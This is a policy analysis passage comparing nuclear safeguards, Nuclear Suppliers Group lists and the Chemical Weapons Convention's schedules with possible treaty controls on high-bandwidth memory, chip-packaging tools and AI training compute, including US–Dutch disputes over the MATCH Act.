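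Packaging companies would object to inspectors learning their yields. A count of 500 rejects in 10,000 packages shows a yield of 95%, which a competitor or a customer negotiating a price would like to know. Inspectors would need to see the reject count, but they could report to member governments only whether the count of stacks balanced. Those governments would then have to trust an agency whose figures they could not check.

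The proposals also leave open how many missing stacks would count as a violation, how quickly inspectors would have to find them, and what would happen next. The American exception stops further shipments to the designer and the packaging site until the exporter resolves the discrepancy. If a treaty did that to one of TSMC's main plants, a dispute over a few hundred stacks could hold up much of the world's supply of AI chips. Governments would hesitate to use such a penalty, so the treaty would need smaller ones, such as more frequent inspections or a lower allowance for rejects in the next shipment.

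## Which features of nuclear trade have no counterpart in chip packaging?

Nuclear safeguards depend on a material that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts, and on an agreed figure for how much of it is dangerous. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has no such material or figure. It also ships in far greater numbers than nuclear equipment and changes faster, and chip designers can do without it if they accept some drawbacks.

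### What inspectors can measure

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which someone could make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA has traditionally aimed to detect the loss of one significant quantity of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon in weeks. For low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment for use in a weapon, the aim has been a year.

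Inspectors check for missing nuclear material mostly through accounting. They take the amount at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 320 kg and ends with 478 kg, then 2 kg are unaccounted for. That is a quarter of a significant quantity, but in a plant that handles powders and liquids it may only be measurement error.

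Nuclear inspectors can also look for traces of material. In 2003 they wiped surfaces at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran that Iran had renovated before letting them take samples. The wipes still picked up particles of enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there. Bonding HBM leaves silicon dust, copper and resin, which are also found in many electronics factories.

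Finished AI chips are easier to find once they are running. Ansari describes data centres that draw heavy, steady power and show up in infrared images. Ansari also describes software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network and processor data, in tests where operators cooperated. No published study reports how often power monitoring mistakes a climate simulation for a training run. None of these methods would find a packaging line.

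No government has agreed on a significant quantity of computing either. The table converts some possible limits into quantities of HBM, based on the assumption that an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak, reaches 40% of that in practice, and carries five working stacks.

| Possible limit | H100 chips | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|
| The 16-chip cluster in MIRI's draft agreement | 16 | 80 |
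| 10^25 operations, spread over a year | About 800 | About 4,000 |
| 10^25 operations in 90 days | About 3,200 | About 16,000 |
| 10^26 operations in 90 days | About 32,000 | About 160,000 |

The largest number in the table is 2,000 times the smallest. Two of the rows describe the same training run at different speeds, whereas a weapon needs the same few kilograms of plutonium however quickly the builder works. Chips also survive the training run, so their owner can start another one the next day.

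High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks are much easier to count than plutonium. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The stacks in a box can be counted exactly. JEDEC's HBM2 standard already provides a register in each stack for the maker, the week of manufacture and a serial number, which a tester can read electronically.

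The treaties that limited American and Russian missiles are a better precedent for this than the NPT. Baker describes how each side reported the number, type and location of its treaty-limited weapons and checked the other's reports with satellites and simple on-site measurements. New START, which expired in February 2026, gave every missile a unique identifier.

Serial numbers help only with registered stacks. Baker writes that inspectors looking for undeclared nuclear sites rely largely on tips from national intelligence agencies, which they then investigate. They would depend even more on tips to find a secret packaging line, because a visit alone would show little unless they caught the machines running or found the stacks.

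### How many stacks change hands

Nobody publishes a count of trigger-list transfers. Each government licenses its own exports, and the NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget, according to an IAEA-published history of the group. Countries with an Additional Protocol report their exports of listed equipment to the IAEA every quarter, but the totals are not public. If each of the world's roughly 440 power reactors received ten licensed shipments a year, which is only an assumption, the annual total would be about 4,400.

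There is also no official count of HBM stacks, but two rough calculations give similar answers. One starts from Bernstein's estimate of $16 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $300 to $600 a stack, that is 27 to 53 million stacks, or an annual rate of 107 to 213 million.

The other calculation starts from packaging. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) reports that Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected output. If each wafer holds 10 to 15 large packages with eight stacks each, Nvidia alone needs 64 to 102 million stacks. The world total is probably above 100 million, or more than three stacks every second.

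That is over 20,000 stacks for each assumed nuclear shipment, but governments would not have to license stacks one by one. Three makers selling to 30 designers, with four packaging sites for each designer, would need 360 approvals. Even a few hundred approvals could take a long time if each required a promise from another government. The NSG endorsed a paper on processing such assurances efficiently in 2016 and finished reviewing it in 2024.

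Machines could count the memory stacks, since a packaging line already tracks its parts and could read each serial number as it tests the finished chip. But even a small error rate would be a problem. A margin of 1%, like the one in the US exception for older memory, would amount to a million stacks a year, enough for 125,000 chips with eight stacks each. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by setting their targets in kilograms instead of percentages.

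### How quickly a limit ages

The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* lists eight versions of the dual-use list between September 1992 and June 2010, an average of one every two and a half years. The shortest gap was about a year and the longest more than four. Since then, new versions have appeared about every three years, with smaller annual updates on the NSG's website. The table lists some of these dates alongside the history of HBM.

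| Year | Dual-use list | HBM | Gigabytes per second, per stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Revision after a three-year review | SK hynix makes the first HBM chip | 128 |
| 2016 | Revision | JEDEC adopts HBM2 | 256 |
| 2019 | Revision in October | Memory makers announce HBM2E | Up to 461 |
| 2022 | Revision in July | SK hynix starts mass production of HBM3 | 819 |
| 2024 | Website update in July | HBM3E enters mass production | About 1,200 |
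| 2025 | Website update in July | JEDEC publishes HBM4 | 2,048 |

The two calendars are surprisingly similar, but the limit on aluminium tubes could stay the same through the 2013 review, while the speed of a memory stack has doubled about every three years. Products also exceed the standard's speed. JEDEC's HBM4 release gave a speed of up to 2 terabytes per second, according to StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025). Siemens (2026) put advanced versions at up to 3.3 terabytes per second.

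Adopting NSG changes into national law adds further delay. The United States adopted the changes the NSG agreed in June 2019 and June 2022 in a single rule in August 2023 (Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, 2023). In the four years after June 2019, memory makers went from HBM2 to showing customers HBM3E.

A minimum limit on memory goes out of date fairly slowly, since anything faster than today's stacks is still above it. It becomes a problem when ordinary products reach it. Graphics memory went from about 32 gigabytes per second per chip in 2015 to 128 in 2025, in a package of about the same size, doubling every five years. Its bandwidth density is now about 0.8, and if that growth continued it would reach the American limit of 2 around 2032. A limit of 5, which would separate HBM2E from HBM3, would last until almost 2040. Long before then, HBM3 would be an old product that more countries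 could make, and buyers would ask why it still needed the strictest conditions.

Limits on training runs become outdated much faster than nuclear limits. Ansari cites a finding that the computation used for the largest runs has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a limit set at the size of the largest run would be only a sixty-fourth of the largest run three years later, the time between two IAEA publications. Ansari also notes a recommendation to raise the European Union's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and review it periodically. The EU's law lets officials change the threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

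Governments can move faster than the NSG when they want to. EU member states told the European Commission on 15 April 2026 that they had accepted further commitments on chips and chipmaking tools, and the new entries took effect on 20 November, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The process took seven months and happened outside the usual consensus of the export-control groups. A treaty could instead define its limit relative to the market, for example as the bandwidth density of the memory generation two behind the newest one in mass production. The limit would then move automatically, and older memory would be released from control without anyone deciding that this was safe.

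### What buyers already hold

China reportedly stockpiled 13 million Samsung memory stacks. AI Frontiers says Huawei and Baidu, a Chinese internet company, bought 6 million of them over nine months in which American officials were signalling that controls would come. The other 7 million, bought in the final month, were probably worth more than $1 billion. Huawei also stockpiled some SK hynix memory, but AI Frontiers gives no figure for it.

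Reaching the ceiling of 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips would require every stack to go into a working chip. AI Frontiers assumes elsewhere that 70% of packaged Chinese chips work, which would reduce the total to about 1.1 million. Nobody outside the companies knows how many stacks remain. The Institute for Progress estimated in March that a million H200s would have about four times the computing power of all the chips Chinese factories could make in 2026. That implies domestic output equal to about 250,000 H200s, or about 330,000 Ascend 910Cs if each has about three quarters of an H200's processing score. Those chips would use 2.6 million stacks a year, so 13 million stacks would last five years. Either China has a good deal of memory left and lacks processor dies, or the stockpile was smaller than reported or more of it has been used.

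The output of tools is harder to estimate because it depends on how well their owner runs them. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to produce HBM through 2026 or 2027, after which it would struggle to expand or to reach newer generations. CXMT also stockpiled immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines need regular servicing, and AI Frontiers proposes that the United States press the Dutch government to ban that servicing. A treaty could set a milder restriction, letting manufacturers service old machines only at sites that accept inspection.

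Controls on loose memory would not cover the memory inside finished chips. The US rule that lets some H200s go to China caps them at half the volume shipped to American customers. The Institute for Progress estimates that cap at 787,000 to one million chips, which would contain 4.7 to 6 million memory stacks at six per chip.

Inspectors under the NPT also had to account for material that existed before inspections began. A state that accepts full-scope safeguards first declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors then check the declaration. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. IAEA analysts measured the americium that forms as plutonium ages and concluded that there had been several operations, so North Korea probably had more plutonium than it admitted.

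A memory stack has a date of manufacture but no record of how many others its owner bought. Sellers have those records, so inspectors could subtract the stacks they find in finished chips from the number each customer received. The remainder would be unexplained stock, including stacks that were legitimately scrapped. This works for imported memory but would fail for stacks made at home by a company such as CXMT, because the only evidence would be the company's own records.

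Another rush to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be harder today than in 2024. The three makers have sold their output through 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, so anyone stockpiling it would have to outbid Nvidia until the next glut.

### AI chips without HBM

Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium, highly enriched uranium or a rarer material that can also sustain a chain reaction, so controls on those materials cover every design. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is only the best current way to supply a processor with data, and chip designers have already built processors without it.

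| Chip | Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | Six HBM3E stacks beside the processor | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, server version | Graphics memory on the circuit board | 96 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole | Graphics memory on the circuit board | 32 GB | 0.5 TB/s |
| Groq's first language processor | On the processor die | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | On a processor the size of a wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s |

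Graphics memory needs no TSVs and no interposer. The memory chips sit around the processor on an ordinary circuit board, as in a gaming computer, but the processor reads data from them more slowly. To write each word or part of a word, a language model has to read nearly all its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A simple model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 GB. An H200 can read that about 69 times a second and an RTX PRO 6000 about 23 times, so one user would wait three times as long for an answer. The gap narrows when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once and use them for everyone.

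Memory on the processor die has the opposite weakness. It is extremely fast but takes up so much silicon that little fits. Holding the same model would take more than 300 of Groq's chips. Training needs even more memory because the system also stores corrections to every parameter. At a common figure of 16 bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes 1,120 GB. Eight H200s or 12 RTX PRO 6000s could just hold that, while Groq's design would need almost 5,000 chips. Cerebras avoids the problem by keeping the parameters in separate machines and sending them to the wafer as needed.

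A treaty that counted only HBM would miss all of these. Listing graphics memory too would be unrealistic, because every gaming computer uses it. A cap on HBM could make graphics memory more plentiful, since memory companies make both from DRAM wafers and could move capacity from one to the other. In 2026 capacity moved toward HBM instead, and the Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia was expected to cut production of some gaming processors by 30–40% to free memory for AI chips.

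It would be better to count processors as well as memory. Cerebras, Groq and Nvidia's chip that uses graphics memory all depend on foundries, so a limit on processing performance would reach them even though a memory limit would not. The memory count would then be a check on the largest class of AI chips, but would miss slower or more specialised ones.

### Would the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules fit better?

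The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for its 193 members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, based in The Hague, inspects the chemical industry. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely they are used for peaceful purposes, and it sets quantities above which a site must declare what it does. Some large plants that make none of the listed chemicals must also report.

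| Group | Example | A site declares above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | 100 g a year, for research laboratories | Any declared production site |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
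| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 for some types | 200 tonnes |

The schedules would suit memory better than the NSG's lists because they cover production and use inside a country as well as trade, so a domestic sale, such as a stack that CXMT sold to Huawei, would count. They also base the scrutiny of a site on quantity, so a university laboratory can go unnoticed while a large packaging house faces inspection.

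A hypothetical packaging version could base its numbers on the earlier conversion, in which 4,000 stacks were enough to complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a year. The inspection level for Schedule 2 chemicals is ten times the declaration level, and the hypothetical version uses the same ratio. Its figures for older memory are doubled because that memory is slower.

| Item | Site declares above | Routine inspection above |
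|---|---|---|
| HBM3 and newer | 400 stacks a year | 4,000 |
| HBM2 and HBM2E | 800 stacks a year | 8,000 |
| Other products from bonders accurate enough for HBM | One such machine | Random selection |

Nothing in the table corresponds to Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, because every HBM stack has lawful uses. The convention can set generous limits in its lower schedules because it bans the weapon itself, whatever chemical it is made from, and the schedules only determine where inspectors look. An AI treaty that allowed large training runs under supervision would not have an equally clear object to ban.

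Annual declaration thresholds also work badly for goods that last. A chemical plant uses up its thiodiglycol, but ten sites that each bought 390 stacks a year would together hold 3,900 after one year and 7,800 after two, without declaring any. The treaty would have to count inventory as well as purchases, and total both across all sites under common ownership.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules are no quicker to change than the NSG's lists. After Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in Salisbury in March 2018, the members added the family of nerve agents involved to Schedule 1, but the change did not take effect until June 2020.

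The schedules also don't list equipment. Governments that control chemical reactors, pumps and valves do so through the Australia Group, an informal body like the NSG, whose lists describe equipment by its size and the corrosion-resistant materials it contains. Controls on bonders and via etchers would need a similar list of technical parameters, whichever treaty served as the model for controlling memory.

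## Would the countries that supply these items agree on one list?

Any list of memory stacks, bonders and via etchers would need the support of the governments whose companies make them. The NSG has kept that kind of support for its own lists for about fifty years. Its procedure lets each member government veto the wording of the lists but gives it very little say over what the others sell.

### How the group decides

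The NSG works by consensus and takes final decisions at a yearly plenary of all its governments, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Organisation*. A Consultative Group meets at least twice a year to discuss the guidelines and the lists. The *NSG FAQ* explains that the group uses the term "participating governments" instead of "members" because no treaty created it.

Any participating government can block a proposed entry on the lists. But each government licenses exports under its own law, so a government that objects to another participant's reactor sale can complain but cannot block it.

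### India's exemption and Pakistan's reactors

In 2005 the United States and India agreed to revive civil nuclear trade, which had mostly stopped after India's 1974 test. Because India doesn't accept full-scope safeguards, the United States had to ask the NSG for an exemption. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement because Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and others wanted stricter terms, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly reaffirmed the country's voluntary halt to testing. The next day, after heavy American lobbying, the group approved the exemption.

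India promised to separate its civil and military plants, put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and follow the NSG guidelines. It kept its weapons, and its plan left 8 of 22 power reactors outside safeguards. If India tested another nuclear weapon, the suppliers would consult each other, but the exemption doesn't require them to stop supplying it. Any one of the objecting governments could have blocked the exemption, but it would have had to hold out against the United States, perhaps alone.

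China joined the NSG in 2004. By then it had built one power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, another country outside the NPT, and had agreed to build a second. The NSG's exemption for older contracts covered both. A few years later China agreed to supply a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma. It said its earlier agreements with Pakistan covered those too, but the United States disagreed. China later supplied two much larger reactors near Karachi, and at the end of 2024 Pakistan began building a fifth Chinese reactor at Chashma. IAEA inspectors have access to these plants but not to Pakistan's military ones. Other governments raised the sales at NSG meetings, but China continued them.

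Pakistan has long complained that the suppliers give India special treatment (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025, *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*). Each side can point to an exception the other received.

Members can also veto new applicants. India applied in 2016, and that year's plenary in Seoul ended without a decision. Diplomats told The Hindu that China had tried to block any discussion, while Brazil and Turkey wanted to agree on criteria first. India is still collecting endorsements. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership during a state visit, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

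An AI treaty could face both problems. A supplier could describe a new HBM contract as part of an old one, and a large power could ask for an exception for a friendly country. Setting a fixed number of stacks for each existing contract at the start would make it harder to pass off new supply as old than it was at Chashma.

### List-making since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia belongs to the NSG, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime, a similar group for missiles. In June 2026 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote that Russia had been using its membership in these groups to veto additions to their lists. The European Leadership Network's *Reforming the London Club* says changes were already difficult by the summer of 2023 and warns that admitting more states makes consensus harder to reach.

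The NSG still updates its lists. In 2025 it amended the entry for turboexpanders, machines that chill a gas by letting it expand. It lowered the temperature range to match how the machines operate and added helium, according to the group's 2026 presentation. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from its 2026 yearbook, describes the 2025 updates as incremental. Corrections like these do little harm to any participant's interests. An entry for bonders or via etchers would harm China's, because China buys both, and Russia would have little reason to help the United States restrict them.

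Where Russia blocked entries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, other governments adopted them anyway. The items that Wassenaar members discussed and then controlled at home include quantum computers, semiconductor technology and 3D printing. This approach is quick and doesn't require Russia's consent, but it includes only governments that already agree. China is not in Wassenaar. It applied to join in the 2000s, as it did to two other supplier groups, but the applications stalled because members had doubts about China's own exports, and China then lost interest.

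The United States has also become a less dependable participant. SIPRI notes that the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

### Where the goods come from

A packaging list would need agreement from far fewer governments than the NSG's 48. The table shows the main suppliers and the governments that have an entry describing the item itself.

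| Item | Countries and companies | Specific national entry |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | South Korea (SK hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron), China (CXMT, starting) | United States |
| Thermocompression bonders | South Korea (Hanmi), Netherlands (Besi), Singapore (ASMPT, Kulicke & Soffa) | None known for HBM |
| Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders | Netherlands (Besi), with Applied Materials of the United States | None known |
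| Wafer bonders | Austria (EV Group), Germany (SUSS), Japan (Tokyo Electron), China (Piotech) | None known |
| Via etchers | United States (Lam, Applied Materials), Japan (Tokyo Electron, SAMCO), United Kingdom (SPTS), China (AMEC, NAURA) | United States |

The last column is a minimum, because national lists change every year and a general entry can cover a tool without naming it. For example, the European Union has listed some etching equipment since November 2025, and a via etcher might have the features that one of those entries describes.

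A company's nationality doesn't determine which government would license its exports. Micron is American but makes much of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. Besi is Dutch but builds many of its machines in Malaysia. The treaty would therefore need Malaysia's signature even though no Malaysian company appears in the table.

Taiwan is the hardest case. TSMC does most of the world's AI chip packaging there, but Taiwan belongs to neither the United Nations nor the NSG, and China would object to any text that treated Taiwan as a state. Nuclear safeguards offer a workable precedent. IAEA inspectors have continued to work in Taiwan since the agency recognised the government in Beijing in 1971, under agreements that also involve the United States. A packaging treaty could likewise have Taiwan accept inspections without being a member.

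### Refusing a sale or recording it

The United States, Russia and China disagree about a great deal, but all three have nuclear weapons and would gain little if another country acquired them. The NPT also supports the lists. Non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to build nuclear weapons, and in return Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to exchanging equipment and knowledge.

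The bargain has never satisfied everyone. Maletta and her colleagues describe developing countries that call the NSG a "cartel" and want all states to negotiate the controls. China takes part in the NSG but has sponsored three UN General Assembly resolutions on access to technology for peaceful uses, in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Disputes also stymied the treaty's latest review, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). But the treaty still gives suppliers a reason to refuse a sale, and the buyer's government has accepted that reason.

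Unlike nuclear export controls, chip controls don't rest on any agreement that China has signed. SIPRI describes the supplier groups' lists as "country-agnostic", whereas the United States has built up its chip restrictions since 2018 to hold back China's military and protect an American lead. Any serious AI treaty would have to include China, since its companies train large models and are learning to make the memory and tools that AI chips need, including hybrid bonders.

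The same list entry would therefore have different effects depending on whether governments used it to deny exports or to declare them. Suppose it covers HBM above 5 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and a chip designer in Shanghai orders 80,000 stacks of HBM3E from South Korea. Under denial, a licensing officer refuses the order, and nobody outside China learns how many stacks the designer obtains elsewhere. Under declaration, South Korea reports the shipment, China reports its arrival, and inspectors later look for the 80,000 stacks in 10,000 finished chips of eight stacks each.

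| Question | Denial | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree? | The exporting countries | The buyers' countries too |
| What happens to a listed sale to China? | Officials normally refuse it | It goes ahead and both sides report it |
| What about stacks that China makes itself? | The controls don't reach them | China reports them like imports |
| Do American factories have duties? | Only when they export | They report stock and accept inspection |
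| What counts as a breach? | A delivery without a licence | An item missing from the records |

The purpose of a list also affects which items belong on it. The United States dropped its control on plasma etchers in 2015 because China already made comparable ones. A declaration list would need them even more in that case, because inspectors would want to know where they are. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* puts Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the level that advanced chips require. If the purpose is to deny China the tools, via etchers may soon come off the list, at the point when a treaty would need to include them.

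In a denial system, a lower limit on bonder accuracy would cost Hanmi and Besi sales. In a declaration system, it would mean more paperwork for them and let every party see more of what its rivals own, so governments would probably disagree less about sales and more about secrecy. Under an American list, only China's factories are a concern, but under a treaty Micron and TSMC's American plants would also have to disclose their equipment.

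The NSG's trigger list both restricts exports and encourages countries to accept inspections, because a country can normally buy a reactor if it accepts full-scope safeguards. US rules give a Chinese company that wants HBM3E no such choice, since it would be refused a licence even if it accepted inspections. A treaty would have to offer that choice, for instance by letting China buy HBM for chips it declared.

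Supporters of tight controls could reply that refusing exports now would bring China to accept inspection later, because only a country short of memory has a reason to admit inspectors in exchange for it. That argument is fair while the shortage lasts, but it weakens each year that CXMT improves its yields. A Chinese government that expects to be self-sufficient by 2029 would have little reason to sign in 2028. The controls also lead Chinese buyers to hide purchases and build stockpiles, which would make a later declaration less believable.

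China can also apply pressure. Since 2023 it has controlled exports of critical minerals and the technology for processing them, and SIPRI writes that it has used these controls to respond to American restrictions and tariffs. Negotiators could end up trading access to minerals for access to memory chips, which would be quite different from the NPT's bargain but would give both sides something to lose. SIPRI suggests the smaller step of reviewing China's pending applications to the Wassenaar Arrangement and the other groups.

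### How the United States exempted its allies

Even the United States and its allies have been slow to agree on a common list. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced scanners, which use extreme ultraviolet light, out of China since 2019. In 2023 it began to require licences for the better models of the previous type, which use deep ultraviolet light. That October the United States began restricting two older ASML models on its own, on the grounds that they contained American parts. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty. In September 2024, eleven months after the American restrictions began, the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models and copied the American wording on lithography into its own rules, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian report based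 on Reuters.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made tools but exempted shipments from more than thirty countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, on the understanding that they had comparable controls or would adopt them. It did not exempt shipments from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

That rule does not list bonders, so the distinction does not affect them yet. If the bureau added them without changing the exemptions, a Hanmi machine shipped from South Korea would need an American licence, while a Besi machine shipped from the Netherlands would not. The same Besi model would probably need a licence if it shipped from the company's factory in Malaysia. Hanmi could fairly complain, and the South Korean government would have a strong incentive to write its own entry. The bureau gave no country an exemption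 for HBM, so Samsung and SK hynix need American licences regardless of South Korean law.

The exemptions left a gap in servicing. According to ChinaTalk, American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain machines in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still are.

### The MATCH Act and the Dutch objection

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act) in April 2026 to close that gap. It would write existing American controls on chipmaking equipment into law and give allies a deadline to match them. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to their equipment. The Senate sponsors set the deadline at 150 days. The Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* gives eight months, which fits the 240 days in the House text.

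By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing the bill. Eastland, citing unnamed sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*, reports that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. He was the last leader whose approval was needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. Negotiators had softened one provision, so that foreign toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so.

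The Dutch government objects mainly to how the controls would be imposed. In June its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told Bloomberg in Washington that he wanted to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands, but that this had to happen "on a voluntary basis" (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). In November a foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach across borders "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government pushes back on US MATCH Act over ASML chip tool curbs*). The government prefers to decide licences case by case (IO+, 2026, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*).

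Money also matters, since China provided about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+. He has also argued that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines sooner.

Supporters of the bill think it is unfair that American toolmakers gave up business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept. According to ChinaTalk, servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a company's income. They also point out that the machines need constant attention, and some experts believe that Chinese factories could not keep them running for a year without it.

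ChinaTalk doubts the technical claim because the engineers who service ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are mostly Chinese, and the factories could hire them. Spare parts would be a bigger problem, though third-party suppliers already sell some. The Hindustan Times cites a Bernstein estimate that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. It expects the bill to speed this up, and notes that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps foreign toolmakers ahead. I think the evidence favours the critics about the long run and the supporters about the next year or two, since nobody has shown that Chinese companies can replace ASML's scanners.

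Some American opponents of the MATCH Act accept its aim but object to its deadline. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, published in amuse on X, a newsletter sympathetic to Donald Trump, argues that a president can already press allies for concessions and that Congress would tell them in advance which offers he may accept. It cites the two ASML models of 2023 as proof that pressure without a deadline works.

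The same objection applies to a treaty with China. Under the bill, no president could lift the core controls on chipmaking tools without Congress, according to ChinaTalk. Unless Congress changed the law, American negotiators could not offer China licences for restricted tools in return for declaring its bonders and via etchers.
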